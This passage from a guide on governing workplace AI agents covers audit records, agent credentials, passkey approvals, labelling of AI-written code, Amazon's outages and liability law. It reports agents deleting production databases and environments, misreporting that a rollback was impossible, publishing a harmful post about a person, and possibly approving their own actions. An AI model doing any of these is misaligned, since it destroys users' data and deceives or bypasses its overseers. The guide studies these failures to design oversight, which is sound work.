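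Whoever controlled the website could have deleted the post, but it stayed up even after the agent published an apology, and the operator let the agent run for six more days. By then, deleting the post couldn't have undone much of the harm. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then ran an article that attributed made-up, AI-generated quotes to him. It took the article down and admitted the error, but an archived copy was still available.

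A private log would have let the operator follow the agent's work without publishing anything. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve a public record of the episode.

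## Recording who asked, who approved and what was done

Shambaugh could only estimate the likelihood of who was behind the post about him, because neither GitHub's records nor the operator's statement could establish it. A company whose agent does harm will face similar questions from customers and its own staff, and it can answer them only if its systems recorded the facts at the time.

### One complete entry

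An audit record is a set of entries, each with enough detail about one action for an outsider to reconstruct it. Suppose the invoicing company has fixed the import setting that swapped one customer's due dates, and now has to repair the invoices already in its production database. Ines, in customer support, gives the agent the task. The agent writes a script but can't run it on production. A separate program does a dry run, requests approval from Tom, a developer, and then applies the change. The names and figures are invented.

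| Field | Entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester and task | Ines, 9 November, 13:40: "Correct the due dates on this customer's stored invoices" | Did the agent do what she asked, or something else? |
| Agent and model | Invoice agent, session 2291, model version 5.2, instructions of 2 November | Which other work needs rechecking if this version makes a typical mistake? |
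| Credentials | Agent's own account for writing the script, "approved changes" account for running it | Did a person or a program make the change, and what else could that account reach? |
| Exact action | The script's full text, which swaps day and month on 46 invoices, with their numbers | Which invoices might be wrong now? |
| Decision | Rule "production changes: ask", then Tom's approval at 14:32 | Which control let the action through? |
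| What the approver saw | Saved copy of the prompt: 46 invoices with old and new dates, the test that selected them, the time of the last backup | Could Tom have noticed an error? |
| Result | 14:33, 46 invoices changed, old dates saved | Did the change take effect, and how can someone undo it? |

Three weeks later the customer complains that 19 more invoices are wrong. The agent's script had looked only for due dates before the issue date, so it skipped an invoice issued in February whose due date had changed from 7 March to 3 July.

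The entry shows where the mistake happened. Ines had asked for all of the customer's invoices, but the agent chose too narrow a test. The prompt listed the 46 invoices to be changed but didn't tell Tom that the customer had others. Future prompts of this kind should state how many of the customer's invoices the change leaves unchanged. Without the saved prompt, the company would know only that Tom had approved a faulty script, and would probably just tell him to be more careful.

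When no person approves an action, the decision field needs different details. For a standing rule, it should record who wrote the rule and its wording at the time, since someone may edit it later. For an automated permission check, it should record the verdict, the reason and the version of the checking model.

### Who writes the entry

The agent shouldn't write its own record. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible when it wasn't, and a log based on the agent's statements would have repeated the error. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, recommends relying on the logs of the system that receives the agent's requests and treating the agent's account as an unverified claim.

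The harness can record each request and approval, but if the request is to run a script, its log may not show what the script does. The database can record every changed row without recording who asked for the change. The company therefore needs both logs, with the same session number in each so that someone can match them.

The agent must also be unable to edit the record. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* lists a tamper-evident trail among the principles that NIST, the US agency for technical standards, published in October 2026. One common method is to put a digest in each entry, a short code computed from the whole of the previous entry. If somebody alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next. Someone with full access could recompute every later code too, so the company should copy the latest code each day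 to an account that the agent can't reach. The method reveals later changes, but it doesn't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

### An identity of its own

When an agent signs in with an employee's password or token, the receiving system records the employee's name. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains sign-in standards, told NIST that the agent's actions then look the same as the employee's in every audit log, so an investigation can't determine which of them was responsible. It reports that some private equity firms have given AI assistants access to their email and document systems this way.

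If the invoicing company's agent worked under Tom's login, and Tom also approved its script, the log would show Tom acting on his own approval. Tom couldn't prove that a mistake was the agent's. An employee could also blame the agent for something they had done themselves.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on common bad habits, calls for each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, bound to the person or system that operates it. The binding matters because ten employees may share one agent. With OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service, the company's sign-in server can issue a token that names both the agent and the person it acts for and expires after the task. The database can then record both names.

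This is harder when a developer runs the agent on their own laptop, because the agent acts under the developer's account by default. NIST accepts that many developers prefer to work this way, and suggests a sandbox or a secured harness for local agents. The company can also give the agent its own user account on the laptop, though this takes some set-up and causes a few permission errors.

Even a separate credential shows only that somebody held it. According to NIST, any person or program with a copy of an ordinary token can use it. The token used to delete PocketOS's database was one Crane had created to manage web domains, so the token alone wouldn't have identified the agent. A newer method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, also requires the holder to sign each request with a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

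### Proving who approved

A click on "Yes" is weak evidence of who clicked, because someone may have used a colleague's unlocked laptop, or an agent that controls the developer's browser could have pressed the button itself. For the few highest-ranked tools, the company can require approval with a passkey, a secret key on a phone or computer that works only after its owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint.

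A passkey used only at sign-in isn't enough. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a warning from Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, that an agent may hold a valid login although nobody has verified what its user specifically wanted. The approval has to cover the action itself, which could work like this for the invoice repair:

1. The program that will run the script computes a digest of the script, its target and the prompt.
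2. It sends the prompt and the digest to Tom's phone.
3. Tom reads the prompt and unlocks the passkey, which signs the digest.
4. The program computes the digest again and runs the script only if it matches the one Tom signed.

If the agent changes one character of the script after Tom approves it, the digests differ and nothing runs. Tom can't read a digest, though, so he has to trust the program to show him the same action that it will run. The agent must therefore not be able to change that program.

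An agent might also ask its user for a password during a task, which would let the agent impersonate the user. NIST warns about this risk in the Model Context Protocol, whose rules advise against requesting sensitive information this way. Employees should never type a password into a conversation with the agent.

Requiring a passkey for every action would make the passkey a weaker safeguard. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which a criminal floods someone with login requests until they approve one to make the requests stop.

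### The state of the standards

NIST began its project on agent identity in February 2026 and is still far from a finished guide. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could keep a tamper-proof log of their actions and intent, and how to trace each action back to a person's authorisation. About 650 responses arrived by email. Ryan Galluzzo, one of the project's leaders, said that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, and that more favoured adapting.

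The concept paper lists standards that the project might use. Four of them support parts of the invoicing company's record:

| Standard | What it does | What it helps to record |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Issues tokens that grant limited access | Which rights the agent had, and for whom it acted |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms who has signed in | The requester and the approver |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own cryptographic identity | Which agent acted |
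| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Which agent accounts exist |

None of the four preserves what an approver saw, so the company would have to build that part itself.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, they require that people can trace each agent to whoever launched it, and that its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet meet all ten. It plans a practice guide with working examples, and NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, invites comments on a rolling basis on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since September.

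The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing agents.

Guidance on incidents is less useful to an ordinary company. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes collecting and keeping evidence among its ten voluntary practices. It mainly addresses organisations that train or test powerful agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. The executive in TechRadar objects that the monitoring described in the guidance covers the model, harness, host computer and network but not the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The objection is fair for a company like the invoicing firm, which can't look inside the model but can read its own database's sign-in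 log.

### Labels on code

The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tried labelling AI-assisted code on a large scale. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, check that its licence is compatible, sign off and take full responsibility.

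Until recently the kernel also asked contributors to name the tool separately. Version 7.0, released in 2026, introduced an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reduced this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising and provided little useful information. Maintainers agreed in October to drop the line, and the documentation no longer mentions it.

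The Linux kernel project stopped requiring developers to label AI-assisted changes mainly because few of them used the label. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried it, about 10%, while one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others feared a backlash. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected to the removal because people can still learn from a rule what the project expects, even if some ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that contributors should understand their code, whatever tools they use.

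Both arguments have merit, but reviewers couldn't rely on a missing label. Of every 100 changes, 10 carried the label. If half of all changes had AI help, then 40 of the 90 unlabeled ones were AI-assisted. The presence of a label is better evidence, because contributors had little reason to add one falsely, but it doesn't show how much the AI wrote or whether anyone read the result.

A sign-off is also weak evidence that someone reviewed the code. It is a line of text that an agent could add in breach of the rule, and it records only a promise that the review took place. It is useful because maintainers then know whom to ask.

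The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to describe which tools they used, which parts of the change the tools affected and how they tested it. If a few prompts produced most of the code, contributors are asked to include them. Maintainers may reject a change without detailed review if its submitter can't explain it.

A company can label AI-written code more reliably than the kernel project, which receives code from strangers and depends on their honesty. The invoicing company's agent commits from its own account, so the server can add the label automatically. The label should also include the model version, which the kernel project dropped from its own. If one version mishandles dates, a developer can find every change it made. The label will still miss code that an employee copies from a chatbot and commits under their own name.

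### A click isn't understanding

In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A log of that experiment could accurately record the person, time and prompt for all 910 approvals without showing whether any tester understood the command.

It helps if the harness also records how long the prompt was open, whether the approver looked at the list of invoices, and any answer they had to type. These details make it easier to detect a careless approval than to confirm a careful one. If Tom approved 46 date changes after four seconds, he can't have checked them, but if he took ten minutes, he may have checked them or just left the prompt open.

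An approval entry doesn't show whether the approver understood the action, so someone has to ask. Once a month, a colleague could pick one approved action and ask the approver to explain it, with the saved prompt in front of them. An effective gate also requires that the approver have the time and authority to refuse, which the entry won't show either.

### Logs of the user's work

A detailed log of an agent's work also records its user's work. It shows what Ines asked for, when she started and stopped, how often she rephrased a request, and which customers' letters she opened. It may also contain passwords. NIST lists logs among the places where people often leave credentials unprotected. The harness should remove passwords before it writes an entry.

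Deleting everything after a month would protect privacy but lose evidence. The executive in TechRadar gives three examples from AI developers' own incidents in 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one. A company can keep the short entries for longer than the sensitive detail:

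| Part of the record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Short entries without customer data | Two years | The employee concerned, and one named person who looks after the record |
| Saved prompts and old values | One year | The same people |
| Full conversations and command output | Six months | Two named people together, for a specific incident |

These periods are a starting point, and the law may set others. Deletion can also conflict with a tamper-evident record, because removing an old entry breaks the chain of codes. The company can avoid this by storing the sensitive material elsewhere and putting only a digest of it in the chain, so that deleting the material leaves the chain intact.

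The company should tell staff what it records and log each time someone reads a full conversation. It should also rule out using the conversations to judge how hard people work, because employees who expect to be judged this way will move their requests to a private account on their own phone, where the company has no record of them.

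## Deciding who answers when an agent does harm

The invoicing company's record shows that Ines asked for the invoice repair, that Tom approved the script, and that the script skipped 19 invoices. It doesn't settle who should answer for the mistake, partly because people use "accountable" to mean different things. Somebody has to explain what happened, and somebody has to pay if the customer lost money. Somebody may also deserve blame if they were careless or broke a rule on purpose.

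### Explaining, paying and deserving blame

These duties can fall on different people. Suppose the wrong dates led the customer's clients to pay months late, and the customer ran up $300 in overdraft interest. Ines can explain what she asked for, Tom can explain why he approved the script, and the developer who built the prompt can explain why it left out the customer's other invoices. The company pays the $300. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, since the test in the script looked reasonable and Tom checked every invoice he was shown.

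Keeping the duties apart also helps the company find out what happened. If Tom expects to be punished for what he explains, he has a reason not to mention that he approved the script in a hurry. Separation helps the customer too. If the company won't pay until it has found a guilty person, the customer has to wait while it settles a question that doesn't concern them.

An agent's tool calls and the text of its script can help explain what happened, but its own account of its reasons is much weaker evidence, as the PocketOS "confession" showed. The agent can't pay for the harm, because it owns nothing and can't owe a debt. Blaming it achieves little, because blame is partly meant to make people see what they did wrong and act differently. An agent's apology usually has no effect on its next session unless somebody changes its instructions or its access. Philosophers disagree about whether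 some future AI could deserve blame, but a company can decide who answers for today's agents without settling that question.

A 1979 IBM training document stated that a computer can never be held accountable. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, concludes that those who deploy the computer may be held accountable instead.

### Who could have prevented the harm

Several people usually had a hand in what an agent did, and each controlled something different.

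| Candidate | What they control | What they usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The user who gave the task | The wording, and whether to use the agent at all | Change the agent's rights |
| The reviewer | Whether the action goes ahead | See what the prompt leaves out |
| The manager who set the agent's rights | Accounts, sandbox, standing rules, backups | Predict each action |
| The employer | Staffing, deadlines, which work goes to agents | Inspect the model |
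| The maker of the model or product | Training, default settings, warnings | See what the company has connected |

The fairest test is who had real power to prevent the harm. A person had that power if they could have known about the danger, could have stopped or limited it, and had the time and authority to do so. The same rule is the title of a section on accountability in Jarmak's book, "Assign responsibility only where control exists".

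Accident investigators use a substitution test, in which they imagine a careful colleague in the same position, with the same information and the same few minutes to decide. If most careful colleagues would have approved Tom's script, replacing Tom won't prevent the next mistake, and the company should look at the person who designed the prompt. About five in six of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so disciplining one of them would have meant punishing someone for doing what most of them did.

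A weakness of this test is that people can reduce their apparent power by not finding things out. Crane says he didn't know that PocketOS's token could delete data. If ignorance were always an excuse, a manager who never checked what a token could do would answer for less than one who did. The test should therefore count what a person in that job could easily have learned. Whether Crane could easily have learned what the token could do depends on how clear Railway's set-up steps were.

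More than one party can pass the test. Crane could have kept the token off the machine, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Neither fact excuses the other party. If they split the financial cost of the harm, their shares have to add up to the total, but each can still owe a full explanation.

To decide where to act first, the company can ask who could have prevented the harm with the least effort. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Ines could have checked all the customer's invoices by hand, which might have taken an afternoon. The developer could have added a count of the unchanged invoices to the prompt in perhaps an hour, and it would be there for every later repair too.

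### Amazon's outages, from both sides

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about events in two parts of the company. In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that shows customers their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's programming agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

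Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

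The newspaper reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same error in December, but points out that an agent made it. The agent chose the deletion, and the permissions allowed it. Amazon is right about the remedy, since a narrower role would have stopped either one.

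"User error" is a poorer answer to the question of who was responsible. If the engineer had broader permissions than expected, somebody had set up that role or failed to check it. Somebody had also let the agent's changes go ahead without a second approval. By the test of real power, much of the responsibility lies with whoever managed access to production. Amazon's fix, mandatory peer review for production access, fits this reading because the engineer could not have introduced it.

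The other events happened in Amazon's retail business, whose website failed several times in early March 2026, once for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

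Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that case, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Some later accounts, such as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, still report the sign-off rule as fact.

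Business Insider obtained further internal documents, which NDTV summarises. According to the documents, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March, in which its AI assistant Q played a part, and 6.3 million in the outage on 5 March. The outage followed a production change that someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, with two reviewers for each change. This is consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule covers every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped to write it.

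The published evidence doesn't settle whether the sign-off rule ever applied. The Financial Times relied on internal documents and unnamed employees, while Amazon sells Kiro and so has a commercial reason to play down the tool's part. In both the December and 5 March accounts, a change reached production without the usual second approval, which matters more than the dispute over AI to a company that wants to avoid such outages.

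A sign-off rule would also have had problems, because it could have made senior engineers answer for work they had no time to read. In a hypothetical team where six junior engineers each produce ten changes a week, a senior engineer who spent half an hour reviewing each change would need 30 hours a week.

### Whether a harm can have nobody behind it

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". In his view, it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so its maker and its operator can't predict it in enough detail. It can therefore do some harm for which neither can fairly be held responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or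 accept the gap.

His argument long predates today's agents but seems to fit them. No one told the agent at PocketOS to delete the database, and neither Anthropic nor Cursor could have predicted that particular tool call.

A person or company can be responsible for harm without having predicted it in detail. Someone who lets a dangerous dog run loose is responsible for a bite even if they didn't know whom it would bite, as long as they knew that dogs like it bite. By 2026, there had been enough public cases of agents deleting data that a company giving an agent the means to delete its database could foresee this kind of harm, even if it couldn't foresee when it would happen or which command would cause it.

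Employers commonly pay for harm that employees cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and they can be liable for harm caused by agents in the same way. The gap in responsibility therefore affects blame more than compensation.

Sometimes an agent will do harm that nobody could have expected, even though everyone took reasonable care. Such accidents happened before AI, but they could become more common, and companies could come to like systems whose failures are nobody's fault. The best answer is to examine the decisions to deploy the agent and to give it its permissions, because a person made those decisions and could have made them differently.

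A more common problem in practice is probably that many people each had a small part in the harm. In Amazon's December case, one person may have created the role, another assigned it, a third set the review rules, and the engineer started the agent. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed. A company can prevent this by deciding in advance who answers for each control.

### The reviewer as scapegoat

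The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite failure, in which a human operator takes the blame for something they had little control over. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator shields the technology and the organisation behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed, when the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still went to the operators. A permission prompt that shows a command but not its effect puts a reviewer in a similar position.

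Reviewers will also make mistakes however hard they try. Suppose a reviewer checks 15 changes a week for 48 weeks a year, 2% of the changes are faulty, and the reviewer catches half of the faulty ones. The reviewer will approve about seven faulty changes a year. Whether any of them causes an outage is mostly luck, so a company that punishes reviewers only after an outage is punishing them mostly for bad luck.

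Reviewers can still fairly be held responsible for some approvals. If nobody ever asks them about an approval, they have less reason to read the next request. A reviewer who had a clear prompt, enough time and the authority to refuse had real power, so it is fair to hold them responsible for ignoring an obvious error. Elish's argument applies to cases where one of these conditions was missing.

Amazon's public wording in the December case nearly fits her pattern, since "user error" puts the blame on the person nearest the agent. But the company named no engineer, and the fixes it published were to the system, which was the right thing to fix even if the statement shifted blame.

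In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded from research on how people use such systems that they can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies instead create a false sense of security, and an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and blame the official who was supposed to catch its errors.

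Green would move the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should be able to review and approve the case. Public review makes little sense for an invoicing company, but the demand for evidence still applies, and the company can get some with little effort from planted requests.

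His finding may be too pessimistic for some agent work. Many of the systems he had in mind produce a score about a person, which an official can hardly check. A developer, by contrast, can check an agent's program by running it and comparing the new invoices with last month's. So some oversight can work, but a company still has to test whether its own does. Until it has, a rule that "a person approves every production change" does little more than identify who will be blamed.

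### A chatbot's mistake before a tribunal

Most harm caused by a workplace agent falls under ordinary contract and negligence law. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied this law to a chatbot in a small claim, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could buy tickets at full price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that would have cost 979.48 at the reduced fare. A tribunal awarded Moffatt the difference of 650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

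Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. That phrase was his reading of the argument, though many people have since quoted it as the airline's own. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

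The decision is a modest precedent. Steve Hedley, a law academic, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis in an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Air Canada also weakened its case by not supplying the contract terms it relied on. The chatbot only gave an answer, whereas an agent may act on its own wrong answer before the customer does.

Still, the same reasoning applies easily to the invoicing company. If its agent emails a customer the wrong due date and the customer relies on it, the company will find it hard to argue that the agent was speaking for itself. If the agent sends an email containing personal data to the wrong customer, that can be a breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The company then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

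### California's ban on one defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect in January 2026 as part of the state's Civil Code. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would apply to both the invoicing company and the maker of its agent if a customer sued them in California.

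The law bars the defense that the AI acted by itself, but defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. If sued over the lost invoices, the company could argue that its hosting provider had wrongly deleted the backups. The foreseeability argument also leaves room for a version of Matthias's gap, since a defendant can claim that no reasonable company would have expected the agent's action.

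A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), written before the bill passed, found no example of a defendant who had won with the defence the bill forbids, and describes the bill as a precaution. It also stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that judges might read the ban as excluding all evidence about the AI system. The exceptions in the final text largely answer that objection.

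A company that is sued will be in a better position if it has a record of who set the agent's rights, and why.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, contains the EU's most direct rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. Overseers who are aware of this tendency may still miss errors, so Green's objection applies to any company that does no more than make them aware of it.

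Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, they must tell the affected employees.

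These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns against concluding that the whole Act was postponed, because nothing already in force was withdrawn.

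Most workplace agents aren't high-risk in this sense. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses. An agent that edits code, drafts replies to customers or files expenses normally falls outside these uses, but one that filters job applications or assesses the creditworthiness of private individuals would normally fall within them.

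The invoicing company could cross this line with the agent it already has. If it asked the agent to read the logs of staff requests and rate each employee's performance, it would be using AI to evaluate workers. This is another reason to use those logs only for investigating incidents.

Article 26 is still a useful standard for everyone else. An employer that has assigned a reviewer without providing training, authority or support can use the article to see which of its own duties it has skipped.

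### Defective products in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless. The injured person has to show the defect, the damage and the link between them, though a court may presume some of this in difficult cases. The directive treats software as a product and, according to DataGuidance, its preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

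Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into their national law. Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, use the original wording, "after 9 December". A *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so the 9th is included. Older products stay under the previous rules, from 1985.

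For workplace agents, the limits on who can claim and for what matter more than the date. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use professionally. PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its bookings database, because it is a company and the data served its business. A freelancer whose agent wiped client files and family photos from a laptop might have a claim for the photos.

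The directive may matter more to the invoicing company as a manufacturer than as a user of agents. If a defect in software it sells injures someone or destroys private data, the company can't avoid the claim by showing that an agent wrote the faulty line. Such harm is unlikely with invoicing software but not with an app that controls a heating system.

For ordinary business losses, the contract with the agent's maker does much to determine who pays. Many makers cap what they will pay, often far below the cost of a lost database. The company should read that clause before it connects the agent to anything valuable, and ask the hosting provider in writing how deletion and backups work.

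### Assigning responsibility in advance

The invoicing company can settle most of these questions on one page before anything goes wrong. It should start by naming one owner for each agent. Suppose this is Mara, the lead developer. She needs the power to suspend the agent immediately without asking anyone, by ending its program, canceling its tokens and holding its outgoing mail. A deputy needs the same power when she is away.

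Mara should never have to prove afterwards that suspending the agent was necessary. An unnecessary suspension loses the company an afternoon of work, but the company may lose its database if she waits until she is certain. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so that decision can require two people.

Naming an owner could lead everyone else to stop feeling responsible and leave Mara to take the blame for the whole company's mistakes. The page should therefore also list what each person controls, and each person should answer only for that.

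| Person | Controls | Answers for | Doesn't answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, who gives the tasks | The request | Stating which invoices she means, and reporting odd results | How the script selects them |
| Tom, who approves changes | Yes or no | Checking what the prompt shows, and refusing when it is unclear | What the prompt leaves out |
| Mara, the owner | Accounts, rules, prompts, suspension | Narrow rights, tested backups, prompts that people can judge | Controls that she asked for and the founder refused |
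| The founder | Staff time, budget, which work goes to agents | Enough time for review, and paying customers for harm | Individual approvals |

Next, each person checks their own row for duties they lack the time or power to carry out. Tom may have only five minutes between calls for an approval that takes twenty. Mara may be responsible for backups when only the founder can pay for a second provider. The company then either gives the person what they lack or moves the duty to someone who has it. The company should repeat this check whenever the agent gets a new tool, because a new tool changes what people have to control.

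The page should also state when an explanation can lead to discipline. A sensible rule is to reserve discipline for knowing breaches, such as lending the agent a production password against the rules, or approving requests unread despite having time to read them. An honest mistake should instead lead to a change in the prompt, the permissions or the workload. People who know this beforehand are more likely to report a near miss.

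Finally, the company should rehearse one failure. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, written after the Amazon outages, recommends simulating outages in a realistic environment before deployment. A small firm can do this in a morning, with a test mailbox and invented customers. In the scenario, the agent has sent 30 customers someone else's invoice, and one phones to complain while Mara is on holiday.

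A colleague plays the customer and keeps the time. The others stop the agent, find out which 30 customers are affected, and check the audit record to see who asked for the mailing and who approved it. They also draft the message to the customers and decide who signs it and who can authorise a refund. Reasonable targets are ten minutes to stop the agent and an hour to produce the list of customers. Afterwards the group identifies which control would have prevented the mailing and whose row it is in, and adds the control if it is missing.

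The rehearsal may well fail because of an ordinary detail. For example, the deputy closes the agent's program, but queued messages keep going out because cancelling the mail token requires a code sent only to Mara's phone. The company then gives the deputy a separate administrator login and repeats that part of the rehearsal the next day.
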